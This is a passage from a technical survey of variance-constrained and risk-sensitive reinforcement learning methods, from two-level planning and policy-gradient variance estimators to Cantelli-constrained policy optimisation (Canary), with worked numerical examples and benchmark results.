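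Trying every $y$ would take too long, so the method sets $y$ to the current policy's mean cost, finds the best policy for that $y$, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each round improves the score, and with finitely many states and actions the process stops after finitely many rounds.

It may stop at the wrong policy, though. Take the example with the gamble and $\lambda=0.3$. The certain 0 scores $5+0.3\times 25=12.5$, and the gamble scores $10+0.3\times 2=10.6$, so the gamble is better by this measure. If the method starts with the certain 0, it sets $y=5$. At the choice, the certain 0 then scores $0.3\times 25=7.5$ and the gamble $10+0.3\times 29=18.7$, so the method keeps the certain 0 and stops. If it starts with the gamble, it sets $y=10$, and the gamble wins by 11.2 to 30. Both policies are stable, and the starting point decides which one the method returns. (Many designers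 would be glad of the mistake.)

Xia and Yu prove that the method always reaches such a local optimum. They also prove that it reaches the global optimum when the possible states and actions form convex sets of real numbers and both the next state and the reward depend linearly on the state and action. The global guarantee does not extend to the navigation benchmarks, because a cost of 1 for entering a circle on the floor is not linear in the robot's position.

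Their tests cover three small problems. The first, a four-period investment problem with three risky assets and one safe one, satisfies the linearity conditions. From five starting targets, the method always reached an expected final wealth of about 10.1 for an initial wealth of 1, which agrees with the formula Li and Ng published in 2000. In the second problem, the agent sets the service rate of a queue for four periods, and the costs depend on that rate and on the work still waiting. This problem is linear for the starting workloads they used, and the method again found the same global optimum as a search over a grid of targets.

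In the third problem, a shop orders stock over ten periods with random demand. Stock comes in whole units, from 0 to 10, so the global guarantee does not apply. The method always found the global optimum when the initial stock was 0 to 4. When it was 5 or more, the method sometimes stopped at a different local optimum, depending on the starting target, although the scores were close. Xia and Yu knew the transition probabilities in all three problems, so they test planning rather than learning from experience.

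The underlying idea is older than the algorithm. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz mention it in a remark as another way to solve the investment problem. *Minimizing Volatility* (2026) applies it to the long-run variance of a process that never ends. For each fixed target, the task is ordinary average-cost minimisation, so the only remaining step is to find the target.

Penalising variance can fail to find the best policy under a variance limit. In the task where the costly action is available half the time, the best policy under a penalty always has $p=0$ or $p=0.5$, so no choice of $\lambda$ would lead the two-level method to the optimum of $p=0.2$. The identity for variance can be used to handle the limit directly. A policy has a variance of at most 16 exactly when *some* target $y$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[(C-y)^2]\le 16$, and for a fixed $y$ this is an ordinary expected-cost limit on a modified cost.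 In the original choice between 0 and 10, the target $y=2$ gives $p\le 0.2$ and the target $y=8$ gives $p\ge 0.8$. With $y=5$ the squared distance is always 25, so no policy meets the limit for that target. Each target gives a convex set, but the variance limit is hard to optimise because it requires a search over targets.

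## How do policy-gradient methods enforce a variance limit?

The planning methods in the last section need the transition probabilities, and even with these, the search over targets can be slow. An agent that learns from sampled episodes can instead follow a policy gradient to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change to the parameters would improve. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, used this approach because of the hardness results of Mannor and Tsitsiklis. The approach requires the gradient of the variance, which is difficult to estimate.

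### The gradient of episode variance

Episode variance is $\mathbb{E}[C^2]-\mathbb{E}[C]^2$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla\operatorname{Var}(C)=\nabla\mathbb{E}[C^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[C]\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[C].$$

Both gradients on the right are gradients of an expectation, which REINFORCE can estimate. For an episode $\tau$, let

$$z(\tau)=\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

which is the direction that makes the actions of that episode more likely. The parameters affect the probability of an episode only through the action probabilities, so $\nabla\mathbb{E}[C]=\mathbb{E}[Cz]$ and $\nabla\mathbb{E}[C^2]=\mathbb{E}[C^2z]$. Therefore

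$$\nabla\operatorname{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}[C^2z]-2\,\mathbb{E}[C]\,\mathbb{E}[Cz].$$

In the earlier choice between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 10, let the parameter $p$ be the probability of the costly action. Then $z$ is $1/p$ after the costly action and $-1/(1-p)$ after the other. The zero-cost action contributes nothing to either expectation, so $\mathbb{E}[Cz]=p\times 10/p=10$ and $\mathbb{E}[C^2z]=100$. The gradient of the variance is $100-200p$, which matches the result of differentiating the variance, $100\,p(1-p)$, directly.

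The difficulty is in estimating the product of two expectations. If an agent estimates it from a single episode as $C$ times $Cz$, the estimate averages $\mathbb{E}[C^2z]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[C]\,\mathbb{E}[Cz]$. In the example, the gradient estimate then averages $100-200=-100$ for every $p$. At $p=0.1$ the true gradient is $+80$, so the agent should take the costly action less often to reduce variance, but this estimate would make it take that action more often.

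The agent can solve the problem with two independent episodes by taking $C$ from one and $Cz$ from the other. With a batch of $N$ episodes, it could multiply the average of $C$ by the average of $Cz$, but one in $N$ of the products would pair an episode with itself, which biases the estimate. At $p=0.1$ with ten episodes, the estimated gradient averages 62 instead of 80. The bias disappears if the agent multiplies each episode's $Cz$ by the average $C$ of the other episodes.

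### A running mean and a squared penalty

Tamar and colleagues use a running estimate of the mean instead. Their agent maximises the expected return, subject to a limit $b$ on the variance of the return $R$. After each episode it updates an estimated mean $J$, an estimated variance $V$ and the policy parameters $\theta$:

$$\begin{aligned}
J&\leftarrow J+\alpha\,(R-J),\\
V&\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(R^2-J^2-V),\\
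\theta&\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\big[R-2\lambda\max(0,V-b)\,(R^2-2JR)\big]\,z.
\end{aligned}$$

While the estimated variance is within the limit, the last line is plain REINFORCE. Above the limit, the update also gives more weight to episodes with a return near the mean. Suppose $J=10$, $V=24$, $b=20$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The number in square brackets is then 0 for a return of 0, 90 for a return of 10, and 20 for a return of 20, so the update reinforces the average episode far more than the best one.

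The step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both shrink over time, but $\beta$ shrinks faster. For example, $\alpha$ could be $1/k^{0.6}$ and $\beta$ could be $1/k$ at episode $k$. By episode 10,000, the step size for the estimates is then about 40 times the step size for the policy, so the estimates have time to adjust to each change in the policy. This is called a *two-timescale* algorithm. Tamar and colleagues prove that it converges to a local optimum of the penalised objective if the objective is smooth and certain other conditions hold.

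Because the weight $\lambda$ is fixed and the penalty is the square of the excess variance, the policy usually settles slightly over the limit. In the earlier task, the costly action earns 10 but is available in only half of all episodes, and the variance limit is 16. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best policy takes the costly action with probability $p=0.215$ and has a variance of about 16.9. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 brings the variance down to about 16.1. This is close to the optimum of $p=0.2$, which no ordinary Lagrange multiplier could reach. The squared penalty succeeds because each further unit of excess variance increases it by more than the last.

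Tamar and colleagues' experiment is a small investment problem. At each step the agent decides whether to move a fixed share of its money from a safe asset into a risky one, which may default and which it cannot sell for several steps. An agent that maximised only the expected return took more risk and earned more than one that had to keep the variance of its return below 20. They also tried maximising the Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by its standard deviation. That agent almost never bought the risky asset, and they suggest that other measures might be wiser.

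### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, learn the multiplier along with the policy. One reason they give is that a designer is more likely to know how much variance is acceptable than how heavily to penalize it. Their methods, which extend a 2013 paper of theirs, run on three timescales. A *critic*, which estimates the mean and mean square of the return from each state, learns fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest. Each policy update therefore uses nearly correct estimates, and each multiplier update is based on a policy that has nearly adapted to the current multiplier.

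Discounted returns cause an extra problem in a process that never ends, because no episode is ever complete. The agent has to use a recursion like Sobel's, in which the squared return from one state depends on the expected return from the next. The gradient of the variance then contains the gradient of the expected return at every state. The two parts need samples from different distributions because one discounts by $\gamma$ and the other by $\gamma^2$.

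Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh avoid this formula by *simultaneous perturbation*. The algorithm randomly nudges every parameter up or down at the same time and measures how much the penalised objective changes. For each parameter, it divides this change by that parameter's nudge to estimate the gradient. Suppose the objective rises by 3 per unit of one parameter and falls by 1 per unit of another. If both nudges have the same sign, the estimates are 2 and 2. If the signs differ, the estimates are 4 and −4. The averages are 3 and −1, which are the correct values. A policy with 1,000 parameters needs two simulations for each estimate, rather than the 2,000 needed to nudge the parameters one at a time, but the estimate is noisier.

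The step variance of an endless process is easier to handle because it equals the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward, and ordinary critics can learn both averages. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) gives a later version of this method with four step sizes and notes that its policy update closely resembles the ordinary one.

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh proved that their algorithms converge to a local saddle point that satisfies the variance limit. They tested the algorithms on simulated traffic lights, where the cost was the number of vehicles on the roads. The algorithms with a variance limit had a less variable cost than ordinary ones, but a higher average cost.

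Later experiments with neural networks support learning the multiplier, although they limit average torque rather than variance. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots to keep the average torque on their motors below 25%. On HalfCheetah, a fixed penalty weight of 0.00001 gave a torque of 40.8% and a reward of 2,462, while a weight of 0.1 gave a torque of 13.9% and a reward of about zero. The learned multiplier gave a torque of 26.7%, narrowly missing the limit, and a reward of 1,547. On Walker2d, the fixed weight of 0.1 gave a lower torque than the learned multiplier (13.6% against 25.2%) and a higher reward (824 against 592). Learning the multiplier removes the need to search over weights, but it does not always find a better policy than that search would.

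### Turning step variance into a modified reward

The double-sampling problem also has an algebraic solution, which the two-level method of Xia and Yu already used for planning. For any random quantity $X$ and any number $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-y)^2]=\operatorname{Var}(X)+(\mathbb{E}[X]-y)^2.$$

This follows from writing $X-y$ as $(X-\mathbb{E}[X])+(\mathbb{E}[X]-y)$ and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because $X-\mathbb{E}[X]$ has mean zero. The term $(\mathbb{E}[X]-y)^2$ is never negative and is zero only at $y=\mathbb{E}[X]$, so the variance is the minimum of $\mathbb{E}[(X-y)^2]$ over $y$.

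Now suppose that the agent must keep the step variance of its reward $r$ below $v$. With a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, the objective is $\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda(\operatorname{Var}(r)-v)$, where the expectations are over the steps that the policy visits. Substituting the identity turns the minimum into a maximum, because of the minus sign:

$$\max_y\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r-\lambda(r-y)^2\,\big]+\lambda v.$$

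Once $y$ and $\lambda$ are fixed, $\lambda v$ is a constant and the rest is the expectation of a modified reward, $r-\lambda(r-y)^2$. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one reward per step. The algorithm repeats three updates:

1. Improve the policy for the modified reward, with any standard method.
2. Set $y$ to the average unmodified reward of the new policy.
3. Adjust $\lambda$ in the usual way, by comparing the step variance with $v$.

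Suppose that at each step the agent chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent has been gambling, so $y=5$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The certain reward is worth $4-0.1\times 1=3.9$. Both outcomes of the gamble differ from $y$ by 5, so the gamble is worth $5-0.1\times 25=2.5$. The agent switches to the certain reward, $y$ moves to 4, and the step variance drops from 25 to 0.

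If the limit $v$ is 9, the multiplier now falls. When it drops below about 0.038, the agent switches back to gambling. The best policy gambles about 35% of the time, but for any fixed $\lambda$ and $y$ the agent prefers one of the two pure choices, except at the value where they tie. The modified reward simplifies each update but does not remove the oscillation described in the last section.

The method is closely related to the running mean of Tamar and colleagues. For fixed $y$, the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[(C-y)^2]$ is $\mathbb{E}[(C^2-2yC)z]$, which equals the gradient of the variance when $y$ is the mean. Holding $y$ fixed while the policy changes causes no first-order error, because the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[(C-y)^2]$ with respect to $y$ is zero at the mean.

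### Block coordinate ascent, policy iteration and VARAC

Xie and colleagues applied the identity to learning in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018). Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and improving $y$, holding the other fixed each time. According to Zhong and colleagues, who built on this work, the method converges to a stationary point when the approximations are linear.

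Zhang, Liu and Whiteson used the modified reward in Mean-Variance Policy Iteration (2021). Their method keeps $\lambda$ fixed and alternates between updating $y$ and updating the policy, so a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm can handle the policy update, which is the harder step. The same modified reward heavily penalized reaching the goal in the earlier maze experiments, because the penalty grows with the square of the difference between $r$ and $y$.

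Zhong and colleagues' own method, Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic (VARAC), also learns the multiplier and uses neural networks throughout. One critic $Q$ estimates future rewards, and another critic $W$ estimates future squared rewards, both relative to their long-run averages. The policy update has a simple form,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[(1+2\lambda y)\,Q(s,a)-\lambda W(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

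where a larger $\beta$ means a smaller change. The expression in square brackets comes from expanding the modified reward into $(1+2\lambda y)\,r-\lambda r^2$ plus a constant. The exponential comes from a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which acts as a soft trust region.

The duality gap, averaged over $K$ iterations, is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many iterations. Besides the saddle point mentioned in the last section, the proof assumes that the networks can represent the result of every critic update exactly, and that the starting state's influence on the process fades quickly enough. It also requires extremely wide networks. With everything else fixed, the required width grows with the ninth power of $K$, so ten times as many iterations need networks a billion times as wide. Zhong and colleagues report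 no experiments. Their theorem shows that the alternating updates are sound under ideal conditions, but it provides little information about how they behave with networks of practical size.

### Trust-region volatility optimisation

Bisi and colleagues maximise the mean reward per step minus a fixed $\lambda$ times the step variance. They use the current mean $J$ in the penalty $(r-J)^2$ instead of introducing $y$ as a variable. The penalty is one number per step, so its sum obeys an ordinary Bellman equation and has an ordinary policy gradient. An unbiased estimate of the gradient needs three separate sets of episodes: two for independent estimates of the mean and one for the rewards. In practice they use a single set, and the resulting bias shrinks as the set grows.

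An ordinary Bellman equation also makes trust-region methods available. Let $J_0$ be the mean under the old policy. By the identity, the true score of a new policy with mean $J_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[r-\lambda(r-J_0)^2\big]+\lambda(J_1-J_0)^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so a new policy that improves the modified reward, with the old mean as the target, improves the true objective by at least as much. In the gambling example, switching to the certain reward raises the modified score from 2.5 to 3.9, while the true score rises to 4. Bisi and colleagues combine this result with the usual trust-region argument to derive Trust Region Volatility Optimization (TRVO), which in theory improves its objective at every update. The practical version uses the same approximations as TRPO and loses the strict guarantee.

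They first compared a simpler gradient method of their own with the method of Tamar and colleagues on an adapted version of the investment problem. The two methods achieved nearly the same trade-offs between mean return and episode variance, and the new one reduced step variance more. So leaving out the correlations between steps did little harm in this problem.

The other test was trading on the S&P 500 index, with daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. In episodes of 50 days, the agent could buy, sell or hold no position, and paid a fee for each change of position. Its inputs were the last ten daily price changes, its current position and how much of the episode remained. At the same step variance, TRVO earned more than TRPO with a reward of $(1-e^{-cr})/c$, a common way to discourage risk. TRPO with this reward became unstable when $c$ was large. Bisi and colleagues leave trading on data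 from outside the training distribution to future work, so the result does not show that TRVO would control risk in a changed market.

### Variance penalties on fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that another policy collected. *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularization* (Islam, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) also adds a variance penalty, but for a different purpose. To estimate how a new policy would perform, the method multiplies each recorded reward by a weight $\omega(s,a)$, which is how often the new policy visits that state-action pair divided by how often the pair occurs in the data. It then penalises the variance of the weighted rewards.

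Suppose the data contain two actions equally often and each always earns 1. A policy that copies the data has weights of 1, so its weighted rewards have a variance of 0. A policy that always takes the same action has weights of 2 and 0, so its weighted rewards are 2 and 0 and their variance is 1, although the policy earns 1 every time. The penalty keeps the agent close to behaviour that the data cover, which makes its estimates more reliable, but it does not measure how much outcomes vary. Islam and colleagues state that they leave out the randomness of the environment.

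In the reported experiments, the penalty helps most when the data come from random behaviour or differ greatly from what the agent is learning to do. However, the derivation wrongly writes the variance as a maximum over the auxiliary variable, when the identity gives a minimum. If every weight and every reward is 1, the variance is 0 but the formula gives 1.5. The experiments may still show that the modified reward is useful, but that reward does not follow from the variance penalty as defined.

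### Why the mean needs a limit too

All of these methods use gradient descent to reduce variance, and a policy can reach low variance by consistently doing harm. In the choice between costs of 0 and 10, where $p$ is the probability of the costly action, the gradient of the variance is $100-200p$. At $p=0.6$ the gradient is −20, so the agent lowers its variance by taking the costly action more often. With a step size of 0.001, each update increases the distance between $p$ and 0.5 by 20%. After nine updates, the agent always takes the costly action and its variance is zero. If it had started at $p=0.4$, it would have reached $p=0$ after the same number of updates.

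An agent that stops as soon as it meets a variance limit of 16 does little better, since it stops at $p=0.8$. As the last section showed, the allowed policies form two separate ranges, and the starting point decides which one the agent enters. Convergence proofs do not exclude this result. For example, Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of the constrained quantity satisfies the limit. This assumption holds here, because the variance has local minima at $p=0$ and $p=1$, and both satisfy the limit.

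The modified reward shows the cause. To limit the step variance of a separate cost $c$, the agent would use $r-\lambda(c-y)^2$. If $c$ is always 0 or 1, a step with $c=1$ lowers this reward by $\lambda(1-2y)$ more than a step with $c=0$, where $y$ is the fraction of steps that are costly. When 2.5% of steps are costly, the penalty for each one is $0.95\lambda$. When 60% are costly, the penalty is $-0.2\lambda$, so the agent earns a bonus for each costly step. An untrained robot that starts in a cluttered room could easily incur a cost on more than half of its steps, which is when the penalty becomes a bonus.

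Adding an expected-cost limit with its own multiplier $\mu$ corrects the direction. With a limit of 2 on the mean, a policy that always incurs a cost of 10 is 8 over, so $\mu$ keeps rising while the variance multiplier falls to zero. Eventually the penalty on expected cost outweighs the reward for the costly action. The policy then passes back through the middle range, where the variance is highest. The variance penalty opposes this change until $p$ falls below 0.5, so $\mu$ must also be large enough to overcome that penalty.

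In this small example, the variance limit excludes no additional policies, because the mean limit already requires $p\le 0.2$. The variance limit matters when policies share an acceptable mean. A policy with a cost of 2 in every episode and one with a cost of 20 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest both average 2, but their variances are 0 and 36.

Finance has long dealt with the problem by fixing the mean. Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic mean–variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets*, minimise the variance of an investor's final wealth $x$ while requiring $\mathbb{E}[x]=z$. The multiplier for this requirement can take the form of a target $w$, and the agent minimises

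$$\mathbb{E}[(x-w)^2]-(w-z)^2.$$

The target must be higher than the investor's desired mean, because risk is penalized and the agent therefore accepts a mean below the target. For example, if a single bet gains 0.1 per unit staked on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 per unit, an investor who starts with 1 and wants a mean of 1.1 needs a target of 1.5.

The investor may not sell assets short (sell what they do not own), and the agent does not know how prices behave. During training, the agent adds random noise to its portfolio, and some of its trades would break the rule against short selling. Li and colleagues prove that, for a suitable amount of noise, the average portfolio of the best noisy policy is the best portfolio under the rule. The investor then uses only that average. In a numerical example, the algorithm learned the known optimal values. The approach suits training on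 simulated prices, where a forbidden trade harms nobody, but a robot that explored this way near people could break its distance limit during training.

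## Does limiting variance prevent rare, very costly episodes?

A limit on episode variance does restrict rare, very costly episodes, provided that the designer also limits the mean cost. An episode far above the mean adds the square of its distance to the variance, so a policy with low variance can have such episodes only rarely. Cantelli's inequality makes this precise. If the episode cost $C$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for any budget $d$ above the mean,

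$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

The proof uses Markov's inequality: the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold is at most its mean divided by the threshold. If $C\ge d$, then $(C-\mu+u)^2\ge(d-\mu+u)^2$ for any $u\ge 0$. The left side has mean $\sigma^2+u^2$, so the probability that $C\ge d$ is at most $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(d-\mu+u)^2$. Choosing $u=\sigma^2/(d-\mu)$ minimizes this bound and gives the formula above.

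To guarantee a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the designer requires the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ and rearranges:

$$\sigma\le(d-\mu)\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

With a mean of 10, a budget of 25 and a target of 2%, the square root is 1/7, so the standard deviation can be at most 15/7, or about 2.1. If costs were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 7.3 would be low enough, because only 2% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.05 standard deviations above its mean.

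Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the squared form of this condition together with a limit on the mean:

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le d .$$

The second limit is necessary because squaring removes the sign of $d-\mu$, so a policy that always costs 100 would meet the first limit.

### How cautious is the bound?

Some cost distributions reach the bound. For example, a policy that costs 25 in 2% of episodes and about 9.7 in the rest has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15/7. Tangri and Calliess cite a proof by Bertsimas and Popescu that, if costs can be any real number, no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter.

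The bound can be needlessly loose, though, because it ignores the fact that costs in the benchmarks are never negative. The earlier example policy, which costs 100 in 10% of episodes and nothing in the rest, has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. The bound on its violation probability is $900/(900+225)=80\%$, while the true figure is 10%. A policy with this mean and variance could reach 80% only by costing 25 in 80% of episodes and −50 in the others. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean and the fact that costs are not negative, gives a bound of 40%.

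The mean and variance also bound the tail cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} .$$

For the example policy and its worst tenth of episodes, this gives $10+30\times 3=100$, which is exactly right, even though the same numbers badly overstate how often the policy exceeds the budget.

If a policy meets the joint limit at 2%, each episode has at most a 2% chance of exceeding the budget, and the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes is also within budget. Suppose a policy costs 1,000 in one episode out of a thousand and nothing otherwise. Its violation probability is 0.1%, so it passes a chance constraint at 2%. But with a mean of 1 and a variance of 999, its Cantelli bound is 63%, so the joint limit excludes it. A policy with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.1 could still have an episode that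 costs 200, but only about once in 7,900 episodes.

The joint limit also excludes harmless policies. A policy that costs 20 in half of its episodes and 0 in the other half never exceeds the budget of 25, yet its bound is 31%. Even a robot whose 1,000 steps each independently cost 1 with probability 0.01 would fail, because its bound is 4.2%, although fewer than one episode in 50,000 would exceed the budget. This robot would have to lower its mean cost from 10 to about 6.8 to meet the limit.

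### The CPO update

Tangri and Calliess train policies under the joint limit with an algorithm called Canary. It extends the update of CPO, which limits expected cost.

CPO works with *advantages*. The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy, minus the expected future cost of following the current policy from the start. The reward advantage $A(s,a)$ is the same difference for rewards. Achiam and colleagues start from an exact formula for the difference in expected cost between two policies, which adds up the old policy's advantages over the steps that the new policy visits. The agent has no episodes from the new policy yet, so CPO substitutes the states that the old policy $\pi_k$ visited:

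$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\;&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\;&\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[C]+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\\
&\text{average KL divergence from }\pi_k\le\delta .
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a robot has an average cost of 24 per episode, a budget of 25, and four narrow gaps to pass in each episode. At each gap it drives fast with probability 0.25. Driving fast costs 3 more than its average behaviour there, and driving slowly costs 1 less. If it drove fast half the time, each gap would add $0.5\times 3-0.5\times 1=1$ to the cost, and the predicted total would be 28. The constraint allows it to drive fast with a probability of at most 0.3125, at which each gap adds 0.25 and the predicted total is 25.

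The prediction assumes that the robot reaches the same gaps as often as before, which is roughly true within the trust region. Achiam and colleagues also derived a version that guarantees improvement by penalizing policy changes in both the objective and the constraint, but its steps could be very small. CPO uses the trust region instead, which gives a weaker guarantee.

To solve the problem for a neural network, CPO replaces the reward and cost predictions with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It then shortens the resulting step, if necessary, until the original predictions meet the constraints.

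### What Canary adds

CPO can predict the expected cost from advantages because an episode's cost is a sum over steps. The square of that cost does not look like one, but it becomes one if the agent keeps track of its running cost $y_t$, the cost of the episode before step $t$. Without discounting,

$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

If three steps cost 1 each, they contribute 1, 3 and 5 to the squared total cost, which is 9. A robot that has already incurred a cost of 24 would add 49 with its next step of cost 1. Canary adds $y_t$ to the state, along with the current discount factor when costs are discounted. In addition to the networks that predict reward and cost, it trains a third to predict the sum of these contributions. This applies to learning the same technique that made $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ linear in the visitation frequencies for planning.

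The square of the *mean* cost cannot become a sum over steps, because it depends on two independent episodes. Canary predicts the mean cost of the new policy in the same way as CPO and squares the prediction. For a budget of 25 and a target of 2%, the complete Cantelli limit is

$$49\,\mathbb{E}[C^2]+50\,\mathbb{E}[C]-50\,\mathbb{E}[C]^2-625\le 0 .$$

At each update, Canary looks for the policy in the trust region with the highest predicted reward that meets both this limit and the mean limit. Sometimes the trust region contains no such policy, and Canary then follows recovery rules:

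1. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted mean cost within budget, it reduces the mean cost as far as possible.
2. If the mean limit is within reach but the Cantelli limit is not, it reduces the left-hand side of the Cantelli limit as far as possible while keeping the predicted mean within budget.

Both rules ignore reward. The mean comes first because the Cantelli limit only makes sense when the mean is within budget.

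The second rule can favor moderately costly episodes over harmless ones. At a mean cost of 10, the gradient of the rule's left-hand side gives an episode with cost $C$ a weight of $49C^2-950C$, and training aims to make episodes with low weights more likely. The weight is lowest at a cost of about 9.7, and an episode with no cost has the same weight as one that costs 19.4. This effect disappears only when the mean cost falls below 0.5.

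Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far one ordinary update can exceed the limits if costs are bounded. Like the bound for CPO, it contains the factor $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, but here $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. Their experiments do not discount costs, so $\gamma=1$ and the bound is infinite, which means it guarantees nothing about the results below. The bound also does not account for errors in the estimated advantages and costs.

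### Results on three tasks

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four algorithms on three tasks, with a violation target of 2% and 30 training runs for each algorithm on each task. In EcoAnt, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward by running forward and incurs a cost for the energy it uses. PointGoal is their own version of the navigation task in Safety-Gymnasium, and IcyLake is a 4 × 4 grid where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost.

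PPO ignores cost. CPO here limits the probability that an episode exceeds the budget. CPPO uses a multiplier to penalize tail cost, and CVaR-CPO limits tail cost within a trust region. The table gives averages over the second half of training. A run counts as safe if its violation probability over that period was at most 2%.

| Task (budget) | Algorithm | Violation probability | Safe runs | Return |
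|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (150) | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO with indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal (100) | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO with indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake (5.5) | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
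| | CPO with indicator | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task, and 82 of its 90 runs were safe, but its return on EcoAnt and PointGoal was only about 6% of PPO's. Much of PPO's return may be impossible to achieve safely, so the other constrained algorithms are a fairer comparison. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe runs as Canary and a higher average return, although the difference of 2.4 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2.1. On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO had a much higher return than Canary but far fewer safe runs, because its average violation probability was right at the target.

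Tuning does not seem to have biased the comparison in Canary's favour. Tangri and Calliess searched over settings only for CPPO and used standard settings for the other methods. On IcyLake, all twelve CPPO settings they tried left the violation probability between 32% and 37%. However, no one else appears to have run these tests, and the averages describe policies during training rather than a fixed final policy.

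Averaged over the second half of training, every Canary run on EcoAnt and PointGoal broke its Cantelli limit. A 2% target requires the budget to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean cost. In the median run, it was 6.1 above on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, so Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation probabilities were at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The average violation probabilities were 0.2% and 1.1%. Most runs met the target because their cost distributions were milder than the worst case the inequality allows. The distributions were still far from normal, since a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give violation probabilities of around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal.

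Breaking the Cantelli limit may also have reduced reward, since Canary does not optimize reward when a single update cannot satisfy the limit. On IcyLake, by contrast, 22 of 30 runs settled strictly inside the limit and so earned less reward than even this cautious constraint would have allowed.

In a separate test on IcyLake, with a budget of 15 and 500 runs, Tangri and Calliess varied the target violation probability. The actual violation probability settled at a quarter to a half of the target. A designer who wants 2% could therefore try a target of 5%, but Cantelli's inequality would then guarantee only that the probability stays at or below 5%.

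### Counting violations or averaging the worst episodes

The other algorithms in the table limit the tail of the cost distribution directly, and there are several more ways to do this. The following values are for the example policy, with episodes of 1,000 steps, where each step has a cost of 0 or 1.

| Quantity to limit | Applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability, budget 25 | Episode totals | 10% |
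| Tail cost, worst tenth | Episode totals | 100 |
| Tail cost, worst tenth, assuming normal costs | Episode totals | 63 |
| Spectral risk, worse of two random episodes | Episode totals | 19 |
| Certainty equivalent, worst tenth of steps | Single steps | 0.1 |

The indicator turns a limit on violation probability into an ordinary expected-cost limit, which is 0.02 here. Any expected-cost algorithm can then run unchanged, provided the state includes the running cost. However, the indicator gives the same signal for episodes just below the budget as for episodes with no cost.

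The earlier formula for tail cost as a minimum over a threshold $\nu$, which Chow and colleagues used, comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev. With $\nu$ fixed, the formula is again an expected cost on episode totals, because the agent incurs a cost of $\max(0,C-\nu)/\alpha$ at the end of each episode. A policy whose tail cost is within the limit also meets the corresponding chance constraint. CVaR-CPO's policies had a violation probability of 3.8% on EcoAnt, so their true tail cost cannot have been within the limit, and the violations must come from errors in estimation or optimisation.

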